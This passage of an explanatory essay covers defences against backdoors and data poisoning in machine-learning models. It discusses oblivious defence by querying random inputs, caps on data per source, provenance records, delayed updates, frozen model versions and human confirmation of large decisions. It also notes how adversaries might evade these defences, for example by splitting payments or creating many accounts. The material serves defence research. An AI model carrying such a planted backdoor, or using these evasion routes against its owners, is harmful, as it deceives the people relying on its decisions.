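In some cases an owner can remove a backdoor without knowing whether it exists. In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) work out the answer for a given input from the model's answers to other, random inputs, and never rely on its answer to the given input itself.

Suppose the right answer is always 3x + 2, and an adversary has made the model answer 100 instead of 17 when x is 5. The owner asks the model about two random inputs, say 1 and 3, and gets 5 and 11. A straight line through these answers gives 17 at x = 5. The adversary could corrupt some of the other answers too, so the owner repeats this with new random inputs and takes the median. To defeat the method, the adversary would have to corrupt so many answers that the model would fail an ordinary accuracy test.

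The proof requires the model to be accurate on most inputs, which the owner can check with a few clean examples. The random inputs must also follow a known distribution, which is uniform in these proofs. Finally, the true relationship must have a simple form, such as a straight line, a polynomial or certain yes-or-no functions, and the adversary must not control that relationship.

Small errors also grow when the owner extrapolates from the model's answers. In the basic method for linear relationships with n features, the model's typical answers must be 20n times as accurate as the answer the owner wants. To estimate a price to within $1,000 from 10 features, the owner would need a model that is accurate to within $5 on nearly all inputs.

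Goldwasser and colleagues prove that no such method can work for every kind of relationship. If the answers follow no pattern, knowing some of them doesn't help predict another, and the owner might as well collect new data and retrain. Nobody knows of a suitable pattern for the answers of a general language model, so this defence is promising for simple predictions but not yet for assistants.

### Rules of operation

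Owners can also limit an adversary by capping how much data one source can contribute. Kloft and Laskov's work supports such a cap, since they proved that the attacker's share of the data limits how far planted data can move a detector. In their tests, a share of 16 percent was enough for the most distant exploit. If no account can supply more than 0.1 percent of the data, an adversary needs 160 accounts to reach that share. But spammers create thousands of accounts, so the cap should apply to something harder to copy, such as a verified business.

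A cap requires records of where data came from. Draganov and colleagues recommend keeping them and auditing both the data and the finished model, but they didn't measure how much the records help. An owner training a set of voting models could also use the records to put everything from one source into the same part of the training data. Levine and Feizi's guarantee would then apply to sources instead of items, so a vote of 70 to 30 would withstand 19 dishonest sources, however much each one sent.

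Delaying updates gives complaints and corrections time to arrive before the system learns from new data. However, a delay does little against an invented borrower who repays on time for two years, because nobody has anything to complain about. In Christiano's argument, the maximum loss for a retraining system also grows in proportion to the delay.

A frozen version learns nothing after a certain date, so later inputs can't teach it anything. But any backdoor already in it will remain until the owner replaces that version. For a decision that the owner can foresee, such as a large contract, it would be safest to freeze a version trained before outsiders knew about the decision. With an assistant, the owner would have to freeze the memory as well as the model. None of the experiments described so far measured how much accuracy a system loses when it is frozen.

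Owners can also require a person to confirm any decision above a set value. The rule should count related decisions together, or an adversary could split a large payment into many small ones. Ghitu and Wicker suggest highlighting details that have only a weak guarantee, such as the recipient of a transfer, so that users know what to check. They didn't test whether users would catch a mistake.

### When the world changes

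The main objection to freezing or slowing a system's learning is that the system fails when the world changes. A fraud detector that stopped learning a year ago will miss methods that criminals have invented since. Its performance is certain to decline, even though the attack its owner wanted to prevent might never have happened.

The owner can reduce the extra mistakes that come from using an outdated version by limiting adaptation only where the stakes are high. Suppose a bank handles a million payments a day, and an outdated version makes mistakes on an extra 1 percent of them. Using it for every payment would cause 10,000 extra mistakes a day, while using it for only the 100 largest would cause about one. The bank could also run the current version on those 100 payments and have a person settle any disagreements, perhaps four a day. An adversary would then have to mislead both versions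 in the same way, or deceive the person too.

This works less well in a crisis, when the stakes and the pace of change may rise together. If a financial panic changes how customers behave, the two versions may disagree on 40 of the 100 payments, and the staff may start approving those payments without much thought. The bank would then need extra reviewers or have to accept delays to some large payments.

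The bank must also identify important decisions before it makes them, using a measure that outsiders can't falsify. Payment size is usually such a measure. The owner of a network monitor has no equivalent, because a quiet five minutes becomes important only when a flood arrives, and the monitor's task is to detect the flood. The owner therefore can't reserve the frozen version for important moments and would have to run it all the time beside the current one, causing more false alarms as normal traffic changes.
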